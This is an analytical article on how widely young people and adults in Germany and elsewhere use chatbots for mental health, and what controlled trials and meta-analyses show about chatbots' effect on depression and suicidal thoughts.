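Younger teenagers use chatbots this way much less. *Zwischen Fortnite, TikTok und ChatGPT* (Wiedemann, Busch and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,005 people aged 10 to 17 in Germany, which Forsa carried out for the health insurer DAK-Gesundheit in September and October 2025. Among the 644 who used chatbots, 9.8% at least sometimes did so to distract themselves from negative feelings or to feel better, and another 7.8% did so "rarely", for a total of 17.5%. The total is the fairer comparison with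 the foundation's 65%, because people who rarely do something have still done it "at some time".

The share was higher in a survey that included teenagers as well as young adults. Ipsos BVA questioned 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026 for the French data protection authority CNIL and the insurer Groupe VYV. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to a Reuters report by Barbier and Marchandon, which gives no separate figure for Germany. More respondents found it easy to talk about mental health and personal issues with friends (68%) and parents (61%) than with a chatbot (51%), a healthcare professional (49%) or a psychologist (37%).

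Two American polls differ even more than the German ones. In November 2025, the think tank RAND surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. According to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026), the share was 13.1% in a RAND survey a year earlier. If that sample was about as large, the margin of error on the difference is a little over three points, so the six-point rise is unlikely to be chance. About 63% of the users had told nobody, so parents and doctors would notice only a minority of cases.

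The other American poll, for George Mason University, found that 53.6% of respondents were using AI to manage stress or anxiety. About 80% of those aged 25 to 34 did so, and nearly a third did so daily. dpa noted in The Star that use peaked at the same ages in Germany.

Ipsos interviewed 19,000 adults aged 18 to 75 in 18 countries for the insurer AXA's yearly survey between 12 January and 16 February 2026, according to Euronews (2026). AXA's *Mental health* (2026) reports that more than six in ten use AI for mental health questions. The 65% figure for younger Germans looks unremarkable beside that average, though the share varies by country and was 46% in Britain, according to AXA UK's *AXA Mind Health Report finds the UK ranks as having the worst* (2026).

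People who are ill or in distress use chatbots more, though not always by much. The Dutch mental health organisation MIND surveyed 771 people with experience of mental health problems and found that 38% had used generative AI to talk about them (*Zorgelijk of kansrijk?*, 2025). Deutschlandfunk's *Umfrage* (2026) reported a survey in which just under half of people with a mental illness sought help from AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults who use generative AI. Nearly a third of them used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, as did almost half of those in severe psychological distress. The share of the diagnosed group who had recently used a chatbot for their mental health, 56%, is higher than any of these, but that group was also younger.

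The table compares the population surveys. In the last column, shares of "everyone" preceded by "about" were calculated from the published figures.

| Source | Date | Country and ages | Sample and method | What counted | Time window | Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe | March 2026 | Germany, 16–39 | 2,500, online | Talking about one's own psychological problems, as with a friend or therapist | Ever | Everyone | 65% |
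| Ipsos | March 2026 | Germany, 18–34 | Part of a sample of 500, online | Personal matters | Ever | Everyone | 84% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | Germany, 18–34 | Part of a sample of 500, online | Mental health | Ever | Users for personal matters | 41% (about 34% of everyone) |
| Pronova BKK | March 2026 | Germany, 18 and over | 3,485 | Personal matters | Ever | Everyone | 75% |
| *Umfrage* | Published November 2026 | Germany, young people | Forsa poll | Worries or personal questions | Current habit | AI users | Over 25% |
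| Wiedemann and colleagues | September–October 2025 | Germany, 10–17 | 1,005, online | Chatting to escape negative feelings or feel better | No fixed period | 644 chatbot users | 17.5% at least rarely (about 11% of everyone) |
| Barbier and Marchandon | Early 2026 | France, Germany, Sweden, Ireland, 11–25 | 3,800 | Intimate or personal matters | Ever | Everyone | Nearly half |
| HealthDay | November 2025 | US, 12–21 | 1,009 | Help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | Everyone | 19.2% |
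| The Star | Published May 2026 | US, 25–34 | Part of a poll for George Mason University | Managing stress or anxiety | Current use | Everyone | About 80% |
| AXA | January–February 2026 | 18 countries, 18–75 | 19,000, interviews | Mental health questions | Current use | Everyone | Over 60% |

### How the same behaviour can give 65% or 20%

The wording of the question makes the largest difference. In its own barometer of September 2025, Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe asked the same people two similar questions. When asked where they looked, or would look, for information on mental health, 26% chose AI programs. When asked whether and where they had ever searched online for information on depression, only 13% said they had used AI. Among the 16- and 17-year-olds, about 100 people, the shares were 46% and 19%. Asking about depression instead of mental health, and only about past searches,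 cut the share by half or more.

The foundation's figure falls only from 65% to about 49% when limited to the past 30 days. A daily figure would be far lower.

The age range of a survey's sample can lower or raise its result. In the DAK-Gesundheit survey, the share using a chatbot at least weekly rose from 12% of 10-year-olds to 59% of 15-year-olds and then levelled off. A sample that starts at 10, 11 or 12 therefore includes many children who hardly use chatbots for anything. A sample that extends to 39, like the foundation's, includes the whole group aged 25 to 34, where use seems to peak.

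The same number of young people is a higher percentage of AI users than of everyone in the age group, and headlines often drop this distinction. In the DAK-Gesundheit survey, 17.5% of young chatbot users is equivalent to about 11% of all 10- to 17-year-olds.

Together, these differences can change the result considerably even when behaviour stays the same. Suppose that 65% of young adults have discussed a psychological problem with a chatbot, in the foundation's broad sense. Asking about mental health as one topic among several, as Ipsos did, would lower the figure to about 34%. If three-quarters of those people had done so in the past 30 days, a monthly question would give 26%. If younger teenagers then made up a third of the sample and only 11% of them said yes, the result would be 21%. Reporting it as a share of AI users, when three-quarters of the sample use AI, would raise it to 28%,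 close to what Forsa found.

The surveys may still disagree. The RAND survey had no 30-day limit, yet its figure was 19%, so either young Americans talk to chatbots about their mental health less often or the higher results are inflated.

### A check by telephone

The share of young people who discuss problems with a chatbot, reported as 65%, cannot be higher than the share who use AI. *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,003 people aged 16 and over by the digital industry association Bitkom, found that 74% of 16- to 29-year-olds and 78% of 30- to 49-year-olds use AI at least occasionally, for work or privately. Surveying by telephone avoids relying on people who have signed up for online polls.

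If 76% of people aged 16 to 39 use AI, the foundation's result would mean that about 86% of AI users in that age group had discussed their psychological problems with a chatbot. That is hard to believe, because only 44% of the AI users in Bitkom's survey use it for advice on personal questions and 34% for advice on health. Those figures cover all ages, and younger users may well be more open to seeking such advice, but their share would have to be about twice the 44%.

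The ceiling may be higher than it looks, however. Bitkom changed its question in 2026 to ask about regular use, and the share of users in the whole population fell from 68% to 58%. Someone who tried ChatGPT twice after a bereavement and never used it again might not count as a user for Bitkom, but would count towards the foundation's 65%. In the four-country survey for CNIL, around 90% of 11- to 25-year-olds had used AI tools at some point. If that also holds for Germans up to 39, the 65% would require about 72% of everyone who has ever tried AI to have brought it a psychological problem, which is still a high share but no longer an absurd one.

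Telephone interviews have their own weakness on this subject because a person asks the questions. In the experiment by Lucas and colleagues, people held back when they thought a human was listening, so some of Bitkom's respondents may have kept quiet about asking a machine for personal advice. They had less reason to hide that they use AI at all, so the general figures of 74% and 78% are probably more reliable than the 44%, although they are based on a small number of people. If the sample matched the population, it contained about 170 people aged 16 to 29, and the margin of error for that group is six or seven points.

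Online polls tend to find more AI use than telephone polls. YouGov questioned 2,002 people in Germany through its online panel for the consumer electronics organisation GFU. According to GFU's *AI-based chatbots are increasingly shaping communication and everyday life* (2026), 69% use AI chatbots and more than one in four do so daily. Bitkom's telephone figures are 58% and 15%, even though Bitkom asked about AI of any kind, which should have produced more users. The over-65s may explain some of the gap, because only 30% of them use AI in Bitkom's survey and online panels reach them least well. The difference in daily use is large enough to suggest that people who answer online polls are also keener on chatbots.

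### Sampling error and the larger risks of online panels

The margin of error that pollsters usually quote covers only the luck of the draw. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 2,500, the margin of error is 0.019, or about two percentage points either way. If the foundation had drawn its respondents at random and everyone had answered truthfully, the true share would very probably lie between 63% and 67%.

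An opt-in online panel does not meet those conditions. Its members volunteered, usually for small rewards, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to join. Matching the sample to the population on age and sex cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as how many hours a day someone uses ChatGPT.

Suppose, as an invented example, that keen chatbot users make up 40% of young adults but 60% of a panel, and that 80% of keen users have discussed a psychological problem with a chatbot, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 56% of young adults have done so, but the panel estimate would be 64%. This eight-point error is four times the sampling error, and surveying 250,000 people would not reduce it.

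Almost everybody under 40 is online, so the panel's omission of people without internet access hardly matters here. But its members may use the internet more intensively than other people. In the 2025 barometer, for which Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe used the firm Bilendi's panel, half of the internet users had scores that the foundation classed as problematic internet use. Either the threshold was low or the panel contained unusually many people who find it hard to limit their internet use.

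False answers are a particular concern among young adults. In *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, Andrew Mercer, Courtney Kennedy and Scott Keeter (2024) of the Pew Research Center describe a test that asked American opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Of those under 30, 12% said yes, although the true share is practically zero. The researchers also re-examined an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own panel, recruited at random by post, the figure was 3%. Many opt-in respondents had apparently clicked through the survey to collect the reward.

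Such answers distort estimates of rare behaviour far more than estimates of common behaviour. If 10% of the foundation's respondents had clicked at random and said yes half the time, the true figure among the rest would be about 67% rather than 65%. If the same 10% had said yes to everything, it would be 61%. Random clicking by 10% of respondents would turn a true 2% into nearly 7%. Careless clicking therefore has fairly little effect on the 65%, and the habit of saying yes matters more for the answers on suicidal thoughts.

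Automated respondents are a newer threat. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood describes a program he built that used a language model to answer questionnaires as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to weed out inattentive people and simple bots. The experiment shows that such fraud is possible and cheap, but it doesn't show that it is common in German panels. Bilendi is certified under ISO 26362, an international standard for running online panels, but the standard dates from 2009, long before programs could pass for people. Automated answers could raise or lower the 65%, depending on what kind of person the program is told to imitate.

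Of these risks, the make-up of the panel is the most likely to have raised the result, and the gap between the telephone and online polls supports this. A true share between 50% and 65% would be reasonably consistent with the foundation's broad wording, Bitkom's ceiling and the Ipsos survey. A third is a better guess for the share of young adults who have had conversations with chatbots that they themselves would describe as being about mental health.

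### From 17% to over a third in the yearly barometer

The foundation's Deutschland-Barometer Depression appears to show very fast growth in AI use among people with depression. In September 2025, 17% of them had used AI for information on the illness, according to Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe's *Jeder zweite Bundesbürger informiert sich im Netz über Depression* (2025). Far more, 64%, had used search engines, while social media was level with AI. In September 2026, more than a third of people with depression used AI for self-help. The two samples were similar in size and age range, so it is natural to compare the figures.

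But the questions were different. In 2025, the foundation asked whether people had ever searched the internet for information on depression, for themselves or for someone else, and AI programs were one of the answers they could tick. In 2026, it asked what people do to help themselves through a depressive phase. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a miserable day is clearly using it for self-help, but had no reason to tick the box in 2025 because they weren't looking for information on depression. Conversely, a man with a past diagnosis who had asked a chatbot about antidepressants for his sister would count in 2025 but not in 2026.

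Bitkom's figure for AI use in Germany fell by ten points between 2025 and 2026 because Bitkom had changed the question, and hardly anyone believes that use itself fell. The barometer's doubling could be due just as much to its new wording. Some real growth is still likely, since RAND's figure for young Americans rose by almost half in about a year, and Bitkom's rose from 40% in 2024 to 68% in 2025.

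AI was still not the main form of self-help in 2026. According to idw, the leading measures were a deliberate daily structure (54%), becoming an expert on one's own illness (49%), a healthy lifestyle (49%), relaxation techniques (45%) and sport (41%).

Among people with depression, men more often used AI for a diagnosis and practical advice, and women for conversation and emotional support. This makes the two barometers even harder to compare, because a question about information would have missed more of the women's use than of the men's. In the Ipsos survey, more male users (24%) than female users (17%) regarded chatbots as being like a best friend. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because Ipsos surveyed users in general rather than people with depression, and a woman can seek comfort from a chatbot without considering it a friend.

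## Whether the conversations relieve depression

Controlled trials suggest that some chatbots reduce depressive symptoms slightly over a few weeks. Most of the evidence concerns chatbots built for mental health, but nearly all respondents in the March 2026 survey used general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. Two trials from 2026 compared ChatGPT with no treatment. ChatGPT's advantage was about 2.5 points on a 27-point scale in one trial and less than one point in the other.

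### Feeling helped and getting better

In the depression-chat group, 85% found the conversations helpful. Someone can find a conversation helpful and still be just as depressed a month later, because it can make an evening bearable without improving sleep, appetite or drive. To find out whether chatbots relieve depression, researchers have to measure symptoms before and after use and compare users with similar people who did not use a chatbot. The foundation surveyed people once and had no comparison group.

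It also put these questions only to people who had talked to a chatbot about their depression in the past 30 days, so it left out anyone who had tried this earlier, found it useless and stopped. About a quarter of all respondents who had ever discussed a psychological problem with a chatbot had not done so in the past month, which gives a rough limit on this bias. If the same proportion applies to conversations about depression, and all of those people stopped because they were disappointed, the share of satisfied users would fall from 85% to about 64%. Leaving these people out may inflate the result, but it probably doesn't account for most of it.

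Time is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many depressive episodes ease after some weeks or months, and people tend to look for help when they feel worst, so their next few weeks are better on average whatever they do. Statisticians call the second effect regression to the mean. In *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of an AI Chatbot-Based Psychosocial Self-Management Program*, a small study of women with infertility, depression scores in the comparison group improved by 2.16 points over two weeks, while those of the chatbot users barely changed. The researchers had not assigned the women to groups at random, and the comparison group had started with worse scores, so they suggest regression to the mean as one possible explanation. If the women in that group had been using a chatbot, many would presumably have credited it with the improvement.

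High satisfaction is common in surveys of chatbot users. Döveling cites an American study in which 92.7% of young users found a chatbot's mental health advice somewhat or very helpful. But satisfaction does not always match improvement. In a trial described by Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, participants gave ChatGPT and a counselling chatbot called Nancy almost the same marks for empathy, yet depression scores fell further among those who used Nancy. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues more generally that empathy ratings and satisfaction surveys are poor at detecting whether a system is clinically safe.

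### The comparison with psychotherapy

The 65% of respondents with therapy experience who rated AI as better than psychotherapy or equally good were about 41 people who preferred the chatbot and 52 who saw no difference. Another 25 preferred psychotherapy, and 25 gave no verdict. It would be equally accurate to report that 54% rated psychotherapy as better than AI or equally good, since the 52 who saw no difference count toward both figures.

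The more informative comparison is 41 against 25, and a simple sign test shows how easily chance could produce it. The test leaves out everyone without a preference, which leaves 66 people. If each of them had chosen by tossing a fair coin, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 41 to 25, in either direction, would be

*p* = 2 × [C(66, 41) + C(66, 42) + … + C(66, 66)] / 2⁶⁶ ≈ 0.064,

where C(66, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 66. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05, so this one narrowly misses.

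The difference would be statistically significant with the 16% that EAAD gives for psychotherapy instead of the 17.7% from Czaplicki and colleagues, because a split of 41 to 23 gives *p* ≈ 0.033. Whether it is significant therefore depends on two respondents. Both calculations also treat the group as a random sample, but its members came from an online panel, so the real uncertainty is larger. The data are consistent with either a modest preference for chatbots in this group or no preference.

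Even a clear preference would be weak evidence of which treatment works better, because all 143 respondents had discussed their depression with a chatbot in the past month. The group therefore leaves out some people whose psychotherapy worked so well that they no longer think about depression, and some who tried ChatGPT, disliked it and went back to their therapist. Both omissions favour the chatbot. It would be fairer to ask everyone in the diagnosed group who had tried both, however long ago.

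Earlier therapy may also help some respondents get more out of a chatbot. Someone who learned in therapy to question gloomy thoughts can practise this with ChatGPT, in which case the chatbot complements the therapy.

### How researchers measure the effect

Most of the trials use the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), on which people rate how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled them in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. A one-point fall is equivalent to one symptom becoming one step less frequent. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) gives about 3.3 points as a commonly accepted minimum for a change that patients would notice and find worthwhile.

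To compare trials that used different questionnaires, researchers divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. With an effect of 0.4, the average person in the chatbot group ends up with fewer symptoms than about two-thirds of the comparison group. In Kuta's sample, an effect of that size equals a little over two points on the PHQ-9.

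The choice of comparison group matters as much as the scale. Many trials use a waiting list, whose members receive nothing until the trial is over. This controls for the passage of time but not for expectations. Participants know whether they have been given the chatbot, which can affect how they report their own symptoms. A waiting list therefore tends to make a treatment look better than a convincing dummy treatment would.

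### Trials of purpose-built chatbots

In the best-known trial, Dartmouth College researchers tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot they had built. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe the trial in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. The team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults who had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. It randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list.

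After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). This widely reported figure is a before-and-after change, and some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. The comparison with a waiting list is stronger evidence. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported that Therabot reduced symptoms more than the waiting list did. About three-quarters of the users had no other treatment at the time, according to New Atlas, so ordinary therapy is unlikely to explain the difference.

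Therabot contacted users and asked about their mood, whereas ChatGPT users have to start the conversation themselves. This difference may matter for depression, because starting is harder for people with little drive. Heinz and colleagues did not extend their result to other chatbots. They wrote that existing companion chatbots can be very engaging, but that nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat symptoms at a clinical level.

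A larger trial tested Kai, a platform based on a large language model, on people close in age to the foundation's younger respondents. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues studied 995 distressed university students in Israel in 2025, whose average age was 23. They assigned a third to Kai for 12 weeks, a third to face-to-face group therapy and a third to a waiting list. By the end, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 1.99 points more in the Kai group than in the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 2.63). The effect is almost certainly real, but the average is below the 3.3 points that patients would find worthwhile, though some students will have gained much more than the average and others nothing.

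Kai and group therapy had similar results for depression, but the anxiety scores raise doubts about how good the group therapy was. Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and by 2.15 points more than the waiting list, so on this measure group therapy did no better than waiting. Matching it is therefore weak evidence that Kai is as good as a human therapist, which is what ConsultantLive's headline, *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, suggests. Shoshani and colleagues also found that students who felt a stronger bond with Kai improved more. This suggests that the closeness many survey respondents felt may be relevant to recovery, though students may instead have grown closer to the program because they were getting better.

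Four weeks of using Woebot, an older chatbot, also reduced depression at least as much as a standard therapy group led by a clinician, in a trial cited in *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* (Hawke, Hou and colleagues, 2025). Neither that trial nor Kai's compared a chatbot with individual psychotherapy.

### Trials of ChatGPT

Kuta tested both ChatGPT itself and a purpose-built chatbot called ChatMind on 147 English-speaking adults who were not in treatment for any psychiatric condition. One group of 60 was asked to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes. A second group of 44 had nine sessions with ChatMind, which follows solution-focused therapy, a short method that steers people towards small practical steps. The remaining 43 only filled in the questionnaires.

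After three weeks, the ChatGPT group's PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 2.47 points more than the untreated group's, an effect size of 0.44. The ChatMind group's scores had fallen by 2.67 points more, an effect size of 0.47. Both differences were below the 3.3-point threshold, and the difference between the two chatbots was negligible. A second depression questionnaire, which also covers how much the illness disrupts daily life, showed no significant benefit from either chatbot.

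The result for ChatGPT is weaker than it looks. Kuta had not announced this comparison in advance and did not correct for testing four questionnaires. The *p*-value for the PHQ-9 was 0.02, and the simplest correction, multiplying it by four, gives 0.08. Somewhere between 37% and 52% of participants also dropped out; the article's text and one of its tables give different figures. Those who stayed had started with a more favourable attitude to AI, and they knew which group they were in.

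The other trial is larger but has only been released as a preprint. Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety to Nancy, ChatGPT, an e-book about mental health or a waiting list. After 28 days, PHQ-9 scores had fallen 2.13 points more with Nancy than with ChatGPT, and 2.95 points more than on the waiting list. The abstract doesn't compare ChatGPT with the waiting list, but subtracting one figure from the other suggests that scores fell about 0.8 points more with ChatGPT. That difference could easily be due to chance, because the published comparisons have margins of error of about 1.5 points.

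Nancy's advantage over the e-book was 5.81 points, nearly twice its advantage over the waiting list, so the e-book group ended up almost three points worse than people who received nothing. The e-book group may have been disappointed not to get a chatbot, or uneven dropout may have distorted the scores. Either problem could have affected the other groups too, which is a reason for caution about the whole trial.

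Both trials are compatible with an advantage of one or two points for ChatGPT. So small an advantage would be worth having from a free program, but few people would notice it. In the table, a larger fall means more relief.

| Trial | Participants | Chatbot and length | Compared with | Effect on depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 American adults with one of three conditions | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list | Significantly larger fall |
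| Shoshani and colleagues | 995 distressed students in Israel | Kai, 12 weeks | Waiting list | PHQ-9 fell by 1.99 points more |
| Shoshani and colleagues | Same trial | Kai, 12 weeks | Group therapy | Similar |
| Kuta | 147 adults not in treatment | ChatGPT, 3 weeks | No treatment | PHQ-9 fell by 2.47 points more |
| Kuta | Same trial | ChatMind, 3 weeks | No treatment | PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 points more |
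| Zhu and colleagues | 501 adults with at least mild symptoms | Nancy, 28 days | Waiting list | PHQ-9 fell by 2.95 points more |
| Zhu and colleagues | Same trial | ChatGPT, 28 days | Waiting list | PHQ-9 fell by about 0.8 points more (calculated) |

Neither ChatGPT trial involved people like the depression-chat group, all of whom had a diagnosis and most of whom had been in therapy. Kuta excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and Zhu and colleagues admitted people whose only problem was mild anxiety. Kuta's participants also followed a timetable, while many survey respondents may have asked only a question or two. Kuta's participants talked to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the winter of 2024–25. OpenAI had replaced it by the time of the survey, and a newer model may do better or worse.

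### Klein's objection to the meta-analyses

Recent meta-analyses mostly put the effect size of chatbots on depression at around 0.4. Phillip Klein objected, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt, that such averages include studies from many years ago. Older chatbots follow a script or choose from stored replies, so they differ greatly from a program that composes a new answer to each message.

*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, illustrates the problem. They set out to exclude chatbots that merely follow fixed decision trees, yet they analyse a subgroup of rule-based programs among their 11 trials. One of the 11 took place more than five years before ChatGPT appeared. In that trial, reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (2017), Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile gave 70 students either two weeks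 with the chatbot Woebot or an e-book.

That trial also has a suspiciously large influence on the average. Huang and colleagues give it an effect of 3.30, which would be extraordinary for any treatment of depression, while Hawke and colleagues report 0.44 for the same trial. The larger figure may come from mistaking standard errors for standard deviations, which are several times bigger. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explicitly guarded against that mistake and left the Woebot trial out of their average because its figures were in an unsuitable form. When Huang and colleagues removed it from theirs, the remaining results differed much less and still favoured chatbots. They rated the certainty of their evidence as very low.

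Separating the types of chatbot is a better test of Klein's point. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.27 for rule-based programs. The effect was larger for LLM-based programs, at 0.41, but only three studies had measured depression. The confidence interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, so the true effect could be anything from considerable harm to a very large benefit. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, found the same pattern in adolescents and young adults. Chatbots that choose from stored replies had the most reliable effect, while the effect of generative ones was possibly large but not statistically significant.

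Klein is therefore right that much of the solid evidence concerns older technology. Newer chatbots were too recent for many trials to have tested them by mid-2025. Both comparisons slightly favor the newer chatbots, so the shortage of trials doesn't mean they work less well.

Newer meta-analyses have not filled the gap. Shao and colleagues searched for trials in university students up to August 2026 and found only three with suitable data for comparing depression between chatbot users and groups given little or no treatment. One trial tested a rule-based program for stress, another tested a hybrid, and the third tested Kai. Their pooled effect was 0.41, which Shao and colleagues rated as low-certainty evidence. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis published in November 2026, found an effect of 0.40.

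| Meta-analysis | Studies in the depression average | Kinds of chatbot | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 17 comparisons, adolescents and young adults | Rule-based, stored replies and generative | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Du and colleagues | 11 studies, ages 14 and over | Rule-based and LLM | 0.28 (0.09 to 0.48) |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 trials, 2,220 people | Rule-based, older machine learning and LLM | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) |
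| Shao and colleagues | 3 comparisons, university students | One rule-based, one hybrid, one LLM | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 10 studies, 1,301 people | Chatbots using cognitive behavioural therapy | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) |

The effect shrinks or disappears against tougher comparisons. Du and colleagues found that rule-based chatbots beat doing nothing but did not significantly beat self-help reading. Shao and colleagues pooled two trials of MYLO, a problem-solving chatbot, and found that it did no better than ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. The trials had no untreated group, so it is unclear whether both programs helped a little, perhaps because putting a problem into words is useful in itself, or neither did.

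It is also unclear how long any benefit lasts. Most of the trials ended after two to twelve weeks. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites an earlier review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later. Depression often returns, so this would be a serious weakness in a treatment. However, someone who uses ChatGPT whenever a bad phase begins may not need the effect of earlier conversations to last.

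### Prescribable apps and iFightDepression

In its press release, Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe recommended prescribable apps (DiGA) and iFightDepression without naming the studies behind them or describing their effect sizes, participants or comparison groups. Readers therefore cannot tell from the release whether either option would help them more than a chatbot.

The recommendation has indirect support. Huang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of many kinds of digital help, including online cognitive behavioural therapy, which found that it can work about as well as traditional therapy for mild to moderate depression, the group for whom the foundation intends iFightDepression. This makes the foundation's claim plausible, but the finding covers a whole category of programs, and a prescribable app and a guided course could differ widely in how well they work. heise online's *Apps sollen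 gegen Depressionen helfen* (2026) likewise reported that DiGA can help with depression but are limited in crises and on data protection.

The main advantage of both options over ChatGPT is their stability; neither is known to work better. A structured course gives every user much the same content, so a trial from a few years ago is still relevant to the version a patient receives today. Guidance may also help people continue, which matters when up to half the participants in a trial like Kuta's drop out within three weeks. But none of the chatbot trials included a DiGA or iFightDepression, and comparing effects from separate trials would mislead if one compared its program with a waiting list and the other with ordinary care. To find out which helps more, researchers would have to randomly assign people with depression to ChatGPT or iFightDepression and measure their symptoms for several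 months.

### What each view can claim

A few weeks of regular conversations with a chatbot probably ease mild symptoms a little in adults who would otherwise get no support. The evidence is better for purpose-built chatbots than for ChatGPT. Kuta notes that effects of this size fall within the usual range for psychotherapy, 0.11 to 0.61, though volunteers with mostly mild problems are not comparable to patients in therapy. The 85% figure is not evidence of recovery, and ChatGPT may not help people with diagnosed depression as much as it helps trial volunteers.

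The sceptics are right that nobody has shown ChatGPT to be a treatment for depression. Hegerl said in April that the antidepressant effect of AI had barely been studied. That is still largely fair for general-purpose chatbots, but it was too sweeping for AI as a whole, since the Therabot trial had come out 13 months earlier and the Kai trial two weeks earlier. Those trials also contradict any claim that a chatbot cannot affect depressive symptoms because it feels no empathy.

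Specially built and supervised AI has the most evidence behind it, but a purpose-built program is not necessarily better than a general one. Nancy did better than ChatGPT, but ChatMind did not. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* also cites a study in which general-purpose models corrected distorted thinking better than dedicated therapy chatbots on 67% of the measures. Each program therefore needs its own trial. According to EurekAlert!, Kai alerts a human support team, on call around the clock, when a user seems to be in danger. Shoshani and colleagues tested the program and the team together, so their result does not show how much of the benefit, if any, came from the team.

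## Whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts

The March 2026 survey cannot show whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, and no other study has settled the question. In the depression-chat group, 53% had thoughts of self-harm or suicide after using a chatbot, but the foundation had no earlier measurement to compare this with. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody has yet researched whether harmful replies cause users' mental health to deteriorate. idw announced this review of 119 publications in August.

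### Why the wording matters

The press release from Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe describes the suicidal thoughts as "verstärkt" (increased), while Czaplicki and colleagues write in their preprint only that the thoughts followed the conversations. For example, four people with depression might talk to a chatbot, after which one has no suicidal thoughts, one has fewer than before, one has as many as before and one has more. The last three would fit the preprint's wording, but only the person with more suicidal thoughts would fit the press release's.

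So only the press release claims a change, and even that claim is vague. *Verstärkt* can mean that the thoughts came more often, which is how DocCheck worded it, or that they were more intense. The comparison could be with the hour before the conversation or the time before the person started using chatbots, and "after" could mean the same evening or the following week. Both wordings also combine self-harm with suicide, although some people think about hurting themselves without wanting to die.

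The survey question has not been published, so it is unclear which version is right. If the question included the word *verstärkt*, the abstract omits an important part of the result. Otherwise, the press release makes a common symptom of depression look like a side effect of chatbots.

### What the numbers allow

The 53% is about 98 of 185 people. Even if the sample had been random, a group that small would have a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way, so the true share could be from 46% to 60% and may not be more than half. Those 98 people are 18% of the diagnosed group and 4% of all 2,500 respondents.

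At least 70 of the 98 also found the conversations helpful, and at least 52 felt stronger after a conversation.

This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the questions covered a month in which many people probably had several conversations, and one may have helped while another did not. Still, it means the 98 are not simply dissatisfied users.

### Possible explanations

The conversations may have made some people worse, possibly by making them lonelier. In the group, 57% found it oppressive to be talking to a computer program, and someone who already feels alone may feel more so after receiving sympathy from a machine. If this were the main reason, the people who found it oppressive and the people who had suicidal thoughts should largely be the same. The published totals don't show whether they are, because anywhere from 18 to all 98 of the people who had suicidal thoughts could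 also have found it oppressive. The high satisfaction is evidence against the simple explanation that bad conversations upset people, but a conversation can be comforting at the time and still leave someone brooding afterwards.

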